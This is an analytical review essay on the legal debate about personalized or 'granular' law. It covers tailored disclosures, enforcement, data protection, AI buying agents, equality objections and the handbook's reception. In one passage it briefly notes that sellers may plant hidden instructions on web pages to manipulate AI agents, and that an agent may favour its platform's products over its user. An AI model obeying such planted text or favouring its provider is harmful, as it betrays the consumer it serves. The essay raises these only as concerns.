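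It is uncertain whether people would read tailored notices. Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen (2022), in *Personalized Information Duties*, report a study in which cutting a privacy policy to one page hardly changed people's habit of clicking without reading. Busch cites similar results and concludes that personalization might work where simplification has failed. It might, because a traveller to Libya has a reason to pay attention to a warning about Libya. But these studies don't show that making notices more relevant would get people to read them.

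The abstract does not explain how tailoring would reduce discrimination in the sharing economy. A rule could, for example, require a home-rental platform to hide guests' photographs from hosts whose past refusals suggested racial bias. Tailored traffic control would resemble Casey and Niblett's personal speed limits, but would aim to keep traffic moving across the whole city.

These uses benefit different people, which affects whether consent could justify them. A tailored notice helps the person who receives it, so she can reasonably choose whether to have one. A rule against biased hosts protects their guests, and the most biased hosts would be the least likely to agree to it. Traffic control helps other road users, perhaps by sending one driver on a longer route.

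### Why tailored rules are harder to enforce

Busch calls "perfect enforcement" a false promise and argues that personalized law may be harder to enforce than uniform law, even though software can apply a tailored rule automatically.

An authority can check a standard notice against a list of what the law requires, and in countries such as Germany, competitors and consumer associations can too. But the text of the tailored insurance notice might be lawful for a customer who holidays in Spain and unlawful for one who works in Iraq. An inspector would have to know what the company knew about each customer and whether it drew the right conclusion. A test purchase from a new account would reveal little, because the company would have no customer history to act on.

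The scale of online markets makes enforcement harder still. Busch and colleagues describe one or two national inspectors manually checking products on a marketplace that offers thousands, and they argue that digital markets need digital enforcement. CLAUDETTE, an existing tool, scans terms of service for potentially unfair clauses and gives a confidence score, and a person makes the final judgment. It works on terms that everyone can read, so if each customer had different terms, an outside body would first have to obtain them.

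In the 2019 essay, Busch therefore expects private enforcement to become much harder, perhaps impossible, and thinks a public authority would probably have to take over. The authority would regularly audit the algorithms to check whether they used the criteria set by law, and would examine the data for errors and bias. The handbook chapter covers the same issues under the headings "Quality of Data and Models" and "Compliance Monitoring and Algorithmic Auditing".

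Checking the data alone would not be enough, because accurate data can still lead to wrong inferences. In one of Busch's examples, a reader interested in sociology buys Niklas Luhmann's *Love as Passion* from Amazon and then keeps getting recommendations for erotic literature. Busch relies on customer feedback to correct such mistakes. He would also have companies test different notices in randomized trials and monitor what people understood and decided.

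The audits would have to check for deliberate omissions as well as honest mistakes. A seller often gains if a customer overlooks an exclusion or a deadline. Under a uniform rule, the seller has to disclose these terms to everybody. A tailored rule that let the seller leave out "irrelevant" information would give a dishonest seller an excuse to hide them from the customers who most needed to know.

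### Who should hold the profile?

Tailored disclosures also need personal data. Busch thinks the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would require a legislature to create a legal basis for collecting data for this purpose. In many cases the customer would also have to consent explicitly, because ordinary data, such as purchases of unscented lotion, can reveal sensitive facts, such as a pregnancy.

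Busch prefers a double opt-in. Customers could choose between personalized and standard information, and a business would have to personalize only if it already profiled its customers for other purposes, such as advertising. The more a business knew about someone, the more relevant its information would have to be. This is attractive because data collected to benefit the business would also help the customer, without new surveillance.

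Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen agree that the GDPR permits tailored notices with consent. Customers would also need access to the basis for their classification and a right to challenge it. But they think the law should try to reduce the use of personality profiles instead of giving companies another reason to keep them. They cite research that predicted with 85% accuracy whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican, using an average of 68 Facebook "likes".

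Their evidence also casts doubt on consent as a safeguard. In one survey, only 37% of Facebook users believed they had agreed to let Facebook collect and use their data. Tailored notices are meant to help people who do not read notices, but they would first have to agree to profiling, probably by clicking on another notice.

Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen propose moving the data to personal information management systems, independent services that handle a user's data on her behalf. The user would tell the service what kind of information she wanted, and it would select and simplify what traders supplied. Only the service would hold her preferences. Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen complain that EU law imposes extensive requirements on such services but gives no one an incentive to offer them.

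### Tailoring by an AI agent

AI agents could now perform much of this work. In *Consumer Law for AI Agents* (2025), Busch considers agents that buy things for people and points out that consumer law assumes a human buyer. In *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* (2026), he applies the idea to disclosures. An agent can read far more than a person can, so information overload becomes a weaker objection to long notices. The agent could pick out what matters to its user and learn her habits and preferences over time.

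Busch would make traders provide more detail, in machine-readable form. He opposes relaxing the disclosure rules, even though agents can find information elsewhere, because consumers would then depend on the quality of their agents, which many consumers cannot judge. EU law has started to move towards machine-readable disclosure. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format, and "digital product passports", with data on materials, manufacture and repair, will become compulsory for various products between 2026 and 2030.

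Busch describes the change as a move from centralized tailoring by traders or regulators to decentralized tailoring by consumers and their agents.

| | Trader's algorithm (2019–2021) | Data management service (2022) | AI agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the profile? | The trader | The service | The agent, and possibly the company running it |
| Who selects the information? | The trader, under legal rules | The service, following the user's settings | The agent, using preferences it has learned |
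| What does the trader supply? | Different notices for different customers | Full information | More detailed, machine-readable information |

The 2026 version would make traders easier to supervise. Every trader would owe every customer the same information, so an inspector, or a consumer association with suitable software, could again check the information provided against a list. Strictly speaking, this is no longer personalized law, because the legal duty is uniform and only the private use of the information varies.

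In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, introduced a tool that let browsers compare a site's privacy policy with the user's preferences. Busch's 2019 essay attributes the tool's failure largely to a lack of industry participation. An agent would have the same difficulty if traders had no duty to publish usable data.

Supervising the agent then becomes the harder problem. If a large platform supplies the agent, the platform may also obtain the profile, which Specht-Riemenschneider and Görgen wanted to keep from such companies, and the agent may favour the platform's products. Sellers can also try to manipulate an agent, for example with hidden instructions on a web page. Busch raises inequality, opacity and accountability as concerns about relaxing the disclosure rules. They also apply to his preferred solution, since a low-quality agent could overlook the one line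 that matters in a very long disclosure.

### Should vulnerability be personal?

Catalina Goanta, Busch's co-author in 2022, doubts that consumer law should personalize its idea of who needs protection. Her *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability* (2026), from the same series of conference posts as Busch's, gives four objections to the growing view that online platforms can make anyone vulnerable through profiling and manipulative design, and that the law should therefore recognise vulnerability according to the situation.

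Goanta argues that if everyone online is vulnerable, the category no longer identifies those who need the most help, such as children, people with addictions and people with few digital skills. Legal certainty would also suffer, because lower courts in different countries would decide case by case who was vulnerable. She believes profiling predicts social behaviour too poorly to justify treating people differently under the law. She also argues that a focus on technology distracts from ordinary dishonesty, such as influencers not disclosing that a company is paying them.

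The objection about accuracy is much stronger against Hacker's psychometric rules than against a notice based on a buyer's operating system. The danger to especially vulnerable groups depends on how lawmakers design the rules. For example, they could keep the fixed protections for children as a minimum and use data only to add to them. Businesses would still face uncertainty, because they would have to find out what else they owed each customer.

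Goanta suggests starting instead from *Compass Banca*, a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice made the "average consumer" benchmark more realistic. Courts may now consider cognitive biases that are likely to materially distort the decisions of even a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This requires no profiles and would help some buyers whom the old benchmark left exposed. But because it applies to everybody, the owner of the €2 million mansion would get the additional protection too.

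## What do the critics object, and how has the book been received?

Most of the objections so far concern whether tailored rules would work. The critics in Part 2 of the handbook instead think that general rules benefit the people who live under them, and that even a flawless system of personal rules would take some of that benefit away.

### Refining the law or replacing it

Hans Christoph Grigoleit and Philip Maximilian Bender open Part 2 with *The Law between Generality and Particularity* (2021), which separates "evolutionary" from "revolutionary" perspectives. The evolutionary part covers tort law's standard of care and contract law. The revolutionary part covers changes to the structure of the legal system, and their limits. Bender got the idea for his doctoral thesis from this chapter and published the thesis as *Grenzen der Personalisierung des Rechts* ("The Limits of Personalizing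 the Law") (2023). The thesis cites the chapter's critical account of Casey and Niblett's proposals as an example of the revolutionary kind.

Bender defines personalization as increasing the number of factors that count when the law assesses an act. By that definition, the law has always been personalized to some extent. For example, drivers must take more care in bad weather, and German law distinguishes building contracts from other contracts for work, and consumers' building contracts from other building contracts. He calls the extreme case hyper-tailoring, in which so many factors count that they identify a single person.

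His history of general law only partly supports the editors' view that types are a concession to limited information. In the Middle Ages the church, guilds, lords and towns all made rules, so each person was subject to a different set. Absolute rulers then replaced these rules with their own, which had to be general because no ruler could foresee every case. This supports the editors. But merchants also wanted predictable markets open to everyone, and Enlightenment thinkers wanted to abolish the privileges of rank, and better data would not have changed either demand.

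Bender's central objection is that personalized law would reduce people's freedom. The state can tailor rules to people, or they can make their own arrangements by contract and by deciding how to act. He argues that the more the state tailors rules, the less room people have to make their own arrangements. In current private law, general rules set limits in advance and a court may later review what someone did, but in between she decides for herself. She also keeps her affairs private, since the state doesn't need to know anything about her when she acts. A microdirective would remove both her freedom to decide and her privacy.

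This is convincing where an instruction replaces a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", which leaves the first judgment to the driver. It is less convincing where the instruction replaces a sign reading "50", because the driver doesn't make that judgment there either. Default rules leave more freedom still, since Dan can always choose to collect his television. Bender worries that a program setting defaults can use only the preferences people reveal, which tend to favour short-term pleasure over long-term plans. Someone who always borrows to the limit might get terms that suit heavy borrowing, even if she hopes to stop. He calls a law that reinforces such habits "conservative hedonism".

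Bender also expects courts to lose influence. At present a judge decides after an accident what reasonable care required, and such decisions develop the law. But if the dashboard told a driver to go at 43 km/h and she did, a judge could hardly call her careless, because she was not free to ignore the instruction. She could challenge the instruction in an administrative court, but it would have expired long before the hearing, and winning would bring her little. Parliament would lose influence too, because voters cannot debate a law whose effects nobody understands.

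Bender calls the end point of personalized law "micro-socialism". The Chicago school of law and economics wants the law to imitate the result a market would reach. This approach still needs real markets because the state doesn't know what people want. If data supplied that knowledge, the state could give people what they would have chosen, using many separate algorithms instead of the central plan of classical socialism. Bender concludes that a full system of this kind would violate the core of the German constitution, so Germans would have to adopt a new constitution first.

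The label fits only the extreme case. A travel insurer that warns a customer about Libya does not change the market. Bender studies the extreme to learn about milder forms, but showing that the extreme is unacceptable does not show which milder forms also go too far. His economic chapters are more useful on that question. In them he adds up the costs of errors, producing rules, learning them and opting out, and concludes that some intermediate degree of tailoring would be most efficient.

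Francesco Denozza and Marisaria Maugeri call granular law "a consistent outcome of a neoliberal trend" in their chapter's opening heading. Their diagnosis is closer to Bender's than the opposing labels suggest, because he also traces personalized law to Chicago economics. He describes their chapter as a critique based on the history of economic thought. Pasquale Femia's chapter approaches the same choice from the theory of how legal norms come about, and its last section is titled "Politics or Algorithmics".

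### Can the law do without types?

Marietta Auer begins her handbook chapter with a section on "The Inevitability of Legal Typification". Bender cites it to support the point that a rule has to end in a legal category, however many facts it takes into account. Often there are only two categories, as when a driver either pays damages or does not. More detailed data change how the law sorts people into categories but don't remove the need to sort them.

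Auer calls the result "dividual law". The philosopher Gilles Deleuze used "dividual" for a person whom institutions break up into data, in contrast to the individual, who by definition cannot be divided. A profile of Dan would record his wheelchair, age, postcode and purchases, each compared with those of other people.

Auer (2022), in *Autonomy by Algorithm?*, uses a commercial example to explain why this matters. Companies estimate a "customer lifetime value", how much a customer will be worth to them over the years, and give better service to those who score well. Shops have always favoured good customers, but a customer whom a shopkeeper undervalued could once win him over. A company can now score her without meeting her, based on her sex, race, address and financial history. She cannot win it over in the same way, because her behaviour cannot change most of these.

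Auer thinks such scoring also makes discrimination harder to fight in court. A claimant normally points to someone who treated her badly, but here the treatment may be a statistical result that no programmer intended. Her right to withhold her data does not help much either, because the program can score her using data about other people. The lack of intent is a less serious problem than Auer suggests, since EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. But the claimant has to show a pattern across the group, which a customer cannot see from her own terms alone.

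The example also fits shops better than statutes, because personal charm could never change what a statute requires. A law written for the "average consumer" ignores the individual as much as a score does. Auer makes a similar concession in a longer essay, Max Planck Law's *Autonomy and the Digital Person* (2022). She notes that governments have used social statistics since the nineteenth century and that people "have been calculable all along", so she rejects talk of the end of the individual. Her concern there is that digital services train people to consume freedom passively. Tailored law would differ from the old types mainly by using more categories and keeping them secret. A buyer knows she is a consumer, but she may never learn which of a thousand profiles she matches.

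The later sections of the chapter deal with the rule of law and "the Problem of Rule-Following". According to Bender, its closing pages contain a detailed critique of the idea that microdirectives will replace rules and standards. In philosophy, the problem of rule-following concerns what it means to follow a rule as opposed to merely behaving as the rule requires. The distinction matters for microdirectives because a driver may obey the speed shown on her dashboard near a school without understanding that she should slow down because children may run out. If the display fails, she may not know what to do, while a driver who understands the rule can apply it even on a street she has never seen.

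### Is an income-linked fine unequal?

Ben-Shahar and Porat's 2021 monograph, *Personalized Law*, begins with David, who gets a $97 parking ticket in a neighbourhood where a friend with a lower income recently paid $39. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott replies in *Law is Impersonal* that both men are under the same rule, despite the different fines. The rule sets a basic fine and multiplies it by 2.5 for drivers in the upper income band. Income tax works in a similar way, and few people would prefer a poll tax that charged everyone the same amount.

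The reply is correct about the fine, but its reasoning could easily apply too broadly. One could describe any program, however complicated, as a single function that turns a person's data into a result. Since that function would be the same for everybody, even hyper-tailoring would in that sense be one general rule.

Endicott therefore needs a stricter test, and he asks whether the state can give a reason. He imagines a tax authority that replaces tax law with a program that estimates what each person can afford to pay from her spending. The program is free of bribery and favouritism, but the only basis for a taxpayer's bill is the "say-so of the machine", and Endicott calls that arbitrary government. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because most taxpayers could not calculate their own bill under the present law either, with its allowances and reliefs. But an accountant could, and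 could tell them which provision to dispute.

Applied to proposals from the handbook and the debate around it, the test gives different answers.

| Form of tailoring | Can the law state who gets what, and why? | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Parking fine by income band | Yes | Whether income is a good measure of wealth |
| Bank advice after six months of heavy overdraft use | Yes | Where to set the threshold |
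| Different inheritance shares for widows and widowers | Yes | Whether the law may use sex at all |
| Interest cap based on a psychological test | Partly; people cannot check their own scores | Accuracy, and harm to people with the wrong score |
| Contract terms copied from similar "guinea pigs" | Only that similar people chose them | Why the program counts these people as similar |
| Speed computed for each driver | Only the general goal | Why this driver got this number |

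The inheritance example shows that a rule can be general and still discriminate. Endicott's reply answers the charge that tailored law abandons common rules, but not the charge that some of those rules use the wrong criteria. A 2022 post on a University of Oxford law blog suggests a crude scheme with high, medium and low ages for buying alcohol. If the law said what put someone in each band, the scheme could count as a common rule but still use the wrong criteria.

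Bender adds three objections about equality. First, other facts can reveal someone's race or sex, and these are hard to remove without making the predictions worse. Second, a rule that copies existing differences may also deepen them. Third, equality means treating like cases alike and different cases differently, but if a rule considers enough factors, no two cases are alike. This last objection barely applies to the parking fine, since everyone in David's income band pays the same. It is much more serious for the computed speed limit, because a driver who thinks her limit is unfair has nobody to compare herself with.

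Sometimes uniformity is the purpose of a rule. Ben-Shahar compares personalized law to personalized medicine, but Endicott points out that a doctor has no reason to treat two patients alike except to save money. Lawmakers often have other reasons to treat people alike. For example, everyone has to drive on the same side of the road, and a single voting age means the state doesn't have to judge each teenager's maturity. Ben-Shahar and Porat accept both examples. They do not propose to personalize the vote, because democracy depends on equal participation.

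### Reviews and citations

Searches by title in English and German found no full-length review of the handbook, although they could have missed one in a journal that does not list its reviews online. Books on related subjects have received more attention. Lim's "Law by Algorithm" (2023), a 21-page article in the *Oxford Journal of Legal Studies*, discusses the book of the same name by Horst Eidenmüller and Gerhard Wagner. The *University of Chicago Law Review* held an event on Ben-Shahar and Porat's monograph and published the responses online.

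One of those responses, Eidenmueller's *Why Personalized Law?* (2022), rejects the monograph's claim that personalized law can serve whatever goal a lawmaker has. He argues that personalized law fits utilitarianism best, because both start from the individual, and he considers utilitarianism highly problematic. He would rather have governments control the "wild personalization" that powerful companies already practise. His argument addresses another book, but it is also relevant to the handbook's chapter on negligence, which argues for tailoring first from the total cost of care and accidents and then from justice.

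Without reviews, the best evidence of the handbook's reception is how scholars use it. Bender usually cites the American proposals from the law reviews where they first appeared and turns to the handbook for criticism. Three entries in his list of the project's critics are chapters from Part 2. Karavas and Salihu cite the handbook's chapters on default rules and negligence in their footnote on supporters, and its chapters by Grigoleit and Bender and by Auer in their footnote on critics. But the page numbers they give for the negligence chapter, 627 to 688, are those of the 2016 article. This small slip fits the impression that readers know the reprinted proposals mainly from elsewhere and need the handbook for the European criticism.

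Karavas and Salihu's own objection is that supporters of personalized law assume a person's data are a copy of her, so that a rule fitted to the data will fit her. Karavas and Salihu think online advertising shows otherwise, because an advertiser's system constantly reassembles a person's profile for the purpose at hand, with no fixed original behind it. If they are right, an insurer's notice and a traffic instruction might suit different profiles of the same person. This is less troubling for facts such as her computer's operating system than for traits such as impulsiveness.

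The 2022 special issue "Should Data Drive Private Law?" in the journal *Technology and Regulation* is weaker evidence of influence, because Busch co-wrote its introduction and cites his own chapter of the handbook there. He and his colleagues distinguish data as a subject of private law, as a tool for applying it and as a basis for designing it. Granular law belongs to the third category, but the issue's articles concentrate on the first two. The introduction proposes that later work examine which parts of private law are compromises made because data was scarce, and what would be lost by redesigning them. It also extends the idea of granular law from people to things. Sensors already let engineers maintain each lift according to its own condition, and property law might one day distinguish between objects just as finely.

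### The debate in Berlin

Busch returned to the subject in autumn 2025, when he and Alexander Hellgardt, a private law scholar at Augsburg, held a conference in Berlin on law between "singularity and equality". A series of posts followed in 2026, including Goanta's critique of personal vulnerability and Busch's proposal for AI agents. In their introduction, *The Law between Singularity and Equality*, Busch and Hellgardt concede that general law protects freedom as well as equality, because whatever a rule does not consider stays private. In 2019 Busch had described types as essentially a response to limited information. If types also protect privacy, cheaper computing removes only one reason for them.

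Hellgardt, in *Ethical Perspectives on Personalized Law*, distinguishes personalized law, which aims at a rule for each person, from granular law, which divides existing categories more finely. The handbook's editors use the two terms almost interchangeably. He then asks how tailoring would affect three functions of law.

Some laws provide tools, such as contracts and marriage. More varied tools would let people arrange their lives as they wish, and Hellgardt has few objections to them as long as they don't harm others. A new kind of security for loans, for example, might help a borrower but harm her existing creditors.

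Hellgardt is much more doubtful about personalizing other laws, which balance the interests of people who deal with each other. A rule tailored to one party ignores the individuality of the other. Both parties to a contract need the same default rule, and drivers need to know what to expect from the cars around them. A 25-year-old who was still barred from buying alcohol might also be embarrassed. Consumer law pools strong buyers, such as the owner of the €2 million mansion, with weak ones, and together they get better terms than the weak would get alone. If the law removed the strong from the pool, the weak would pay more or have fewer rights, which Hellgardt calls redistribution from the bottom up.

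The third function is regulation, where the state steers behaviour towards a public goal. Hellgardt imagines a government that wants young people to accept unappealing jobs. It might threaten some with a fine and offer others an extra paid holiday, depending on their personalities. He thinks this could raise compliance and spare people who would have obeyed anyway. But it would also give everyone a reason to act as if only rewards motivate them, which is the problem Barry and colleagues identified. Overall, Hellgardt finds few ethical advantages that would justify the intrusion into people's data, even though he leaves privacy out of the analysis.

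### How good a guide is it?

The publisher presents *Algorithmic Regulation and Personalized Law* as a "gateway" to the field and a "catalyst" for research. The evidence that it has spurred research is modest, since much of the later work comes from people who wrote or edited the book. Bender contributed a chapter, and Auer co-edits the series in which his thesis appeared. Karavas and Salihu, who work in Lucerne, are the clearest case of outsiders using the book.

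The handbook is a strong introduction to the private law side of its subject, but it covers less than its title suggests. Karen Yeung and Martin Lodge's *Algorithmic Regulation* (2019), a collection of eleven essays, is a better starting point for readers who want to know how regulators use algorithms. It overlaps very little with the handbook. It has chapters on criminal justice, public administration and the governance of algorithms, and it examines systems that public bodies have used, including one that performed poorly at England's health-care regulator. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* praises the collection for avoiding both excessive hope and "doom and gloom".

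Ben-Shahar and Porat's monograph has a wider range of legal examples than the handbook. The University of Oxford's *Why Personalized Law?* (2022) lists speed limits, standards of care, consumer protection, age limits and even voting rights among the laws it considers. Karavas and Salihu note its discussion of Finland, which already adjusts penalties to income and wealth. But the monograph is by two advocates of personalized law, and the handbook gives critics far more space to develop their case.

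The handbook has no chapter on criminal, tax or administrative law. Fines and taxes have long been tailored to individuals, so leaving them out deprives the book of its best evidence. The lack of administrative law matters even to readers interested only in contracts and torts. Bender argues that a state that tells each driver how fast to drive has moved from private law to administration. He then has to ask whether the instruction is an administrative act, a legal norm or something like a judgment, which affects how a driver could challenge it. Later work covers some of these areas. The Berlin series includes a post on tax policy by Johanna Stark, and *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha 2026) introduces a book about governments that already use algorithms to allocate welfare benefits and assess asylum claims.
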